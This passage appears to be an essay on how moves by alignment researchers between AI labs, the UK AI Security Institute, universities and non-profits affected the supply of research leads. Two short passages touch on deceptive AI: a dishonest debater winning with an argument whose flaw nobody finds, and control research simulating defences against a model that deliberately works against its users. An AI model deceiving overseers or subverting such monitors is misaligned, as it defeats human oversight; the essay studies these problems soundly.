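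None of the announcements, advertisements and interviews that describe these moves measures their net effect. The Alignment Project offers a good opportunity to measure part of it, because 41 shortlisted applicants received no grant. In a few years, researchers could compare how many of these applicants and how many grant recipients are leading alignment teams. They would have to account for the reviewers' attempt to choose the better proposals, perhaps by comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost.

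Counting leads also ignores differences in how useful they are. Irving advised most of UK AISI's teams, so a year of his time there may have improved more research than a year of running one team at DeepMind. His time may also have been spread too thinly to improve any of it much. Either way, his effect on the supply of leads was probably small, unless he deserves much of the credit for the grants.

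### What labs, universities and non-profits gained and lost

The labs lost the people who were hardest to replace. They had plenty of other safety researchers, but most were presumably not ready to run a team.

Labs also train their own leads. Irving told 80,000 Hours that while at OpenAI he hired Beth Barnes, who ran experiments in which people argued over difficult physics problems in front of a judge. She fixed several flaws in the method, then found one that nobody has yet solved. A dishonest debater can win with a long argument whose mistake neither side can locate. Barnes went on to found METR. Irving might have hired others like her if he had stayed at DeepMind, and any comparison with the people he mentored in government should include this possible loss.

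UK AISI gave junior researchers an unusual amount of responsibility. In its 2025 advertisement for a manager of alignment research, it promised a team with great freedom to choose research topics, and coaching from Irving and Gal. Xander Davies became head of its red team at an age when a lab might also have trusted him with a team, but a government ministry rarely would have. Mentoring is now the weak point, because the institute has since lost both Irving and Gal, and Resolution is not yet hiring people who need mentors.

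Universities seem to have benefited on balance. Oxford gave up some of Gal and Summerfield's time, and their doctoral students may have seen less of them, but it kept both professors. By lending them, Oxford also helped, if only indirectly, to make possible a programme that gave grants to universities in several countries. The benefit is uneven because the universities that lent scientists are not necessarily those that received grants.

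Non-profits both lost and gained senior people. Christiano left the Alignment Research Center to work for the US government. Two years later, Resolution's founders described the center as an excellent institution that was expanding, so it evidently survived his departure. Timaeus lost its head of research and three other senior people to Resolution. The four can continue their work with far more money, but it is less clear what Timaeus will do without them.

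Other UK AISI staff have moved to non-profits in roles outside research. Brigit Goebelbecker spent two years working on strategy with the institute's executives before becoming the first chief executive of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that studies cooperation between AI systems and people (*CAIF Appoints First CEO*, 2026). Tom Reed, who worked on testing models before release, went to the think tank GovAI and then became a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, where he interviewed Irving. Holness-Tofts now helps run his own organisation and mentors people who want to found one. He had worked at 80,000 Hours before joining the institute, so his move was partly a return to the non-profit sector.

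These three don't add to the number of research leads, but they may ease the shortage a little, because a scientist with a good chief executive or operations manager has more time for research. Resolution also needed such people, and one of its founders had already run a £27 million grant programme.

### Whether government needed them more

Irving argued in 2024 that government was shorter of technical people than the labs' safety teams were. His argument was strong at the time, because DeepMind could replace some of his work, but officials had few other people who could check the technical details of an international agreement.

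The institute's research on control gives some support to his view, because it began before any developer had deployed defences against a model that deliberately worked against its users. Researchers had to simulate such defences, with one team building them and another trying to get past them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since installed systems that review what their AI agents have done. Irving mentions this progress in *Reflections on AISI* but does not claim that the institute caused it, and the companies had their own reasons to build them.

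Some technical researchers rank policy above their own kind of work. Jeremy Gillen, of Resolution's agent foundations team, considers delaying or stopping the race to superintelligence generally more important than technical safety work. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down was "now", and that agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough. If so, a scientist who can persuade one of those people could achieve more than another laboratory team would. But Irving also thought it would be hard for one company or country to slow down alone, so persuading a single government may achieve little.

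The opposing argument is that good alignment research is even scarcer than good advice. A government that understands the danger can try to gain time, but that time is useful only if researchers have promising ideas and the people to pursue them. On this view, an original scientist should not leave research to brief ministers, because someone with less research ability could learn to give much of the advice. Irving's later change of mind about independent research weakens this objection, since a scientist who moves to government does not have to give up research.

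OpenAI argues that frontier labs are uniquely placed to do alignment research that requires the newest models and large amounts of computing power, but accepts that they have no lasting advantage in many other useful kinds of research. A specialist in training methods for the largest models might therefore lose a great deal by leaving a lab, while a theorist could continue much as before.

Government work is also much less valuable if nobody in power listens. After CAISI's experience in the Anthropic dispute, a research lead choosing between a lab and a government job in December 2026 has less reason to believe Irving's argument if the government job is in Washington than if it is in London.

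Even in London, the argument for joining government was strongest for the first few people to move. Each additional lead probably made less difference as UK AISI grew to 100 technical staff. The next lead could make much more difference, because the institute has lost its chief scientist, its chief technology officer and one of its original research directors. Irving agrees that it is an especially good time for technical people to work in government. He left for family reasons, so his departure is not evidence that he changed his mind. However, his new organisation can offer the same candidates money, freedom and an interesting research programme, which makes them harder to recruit.
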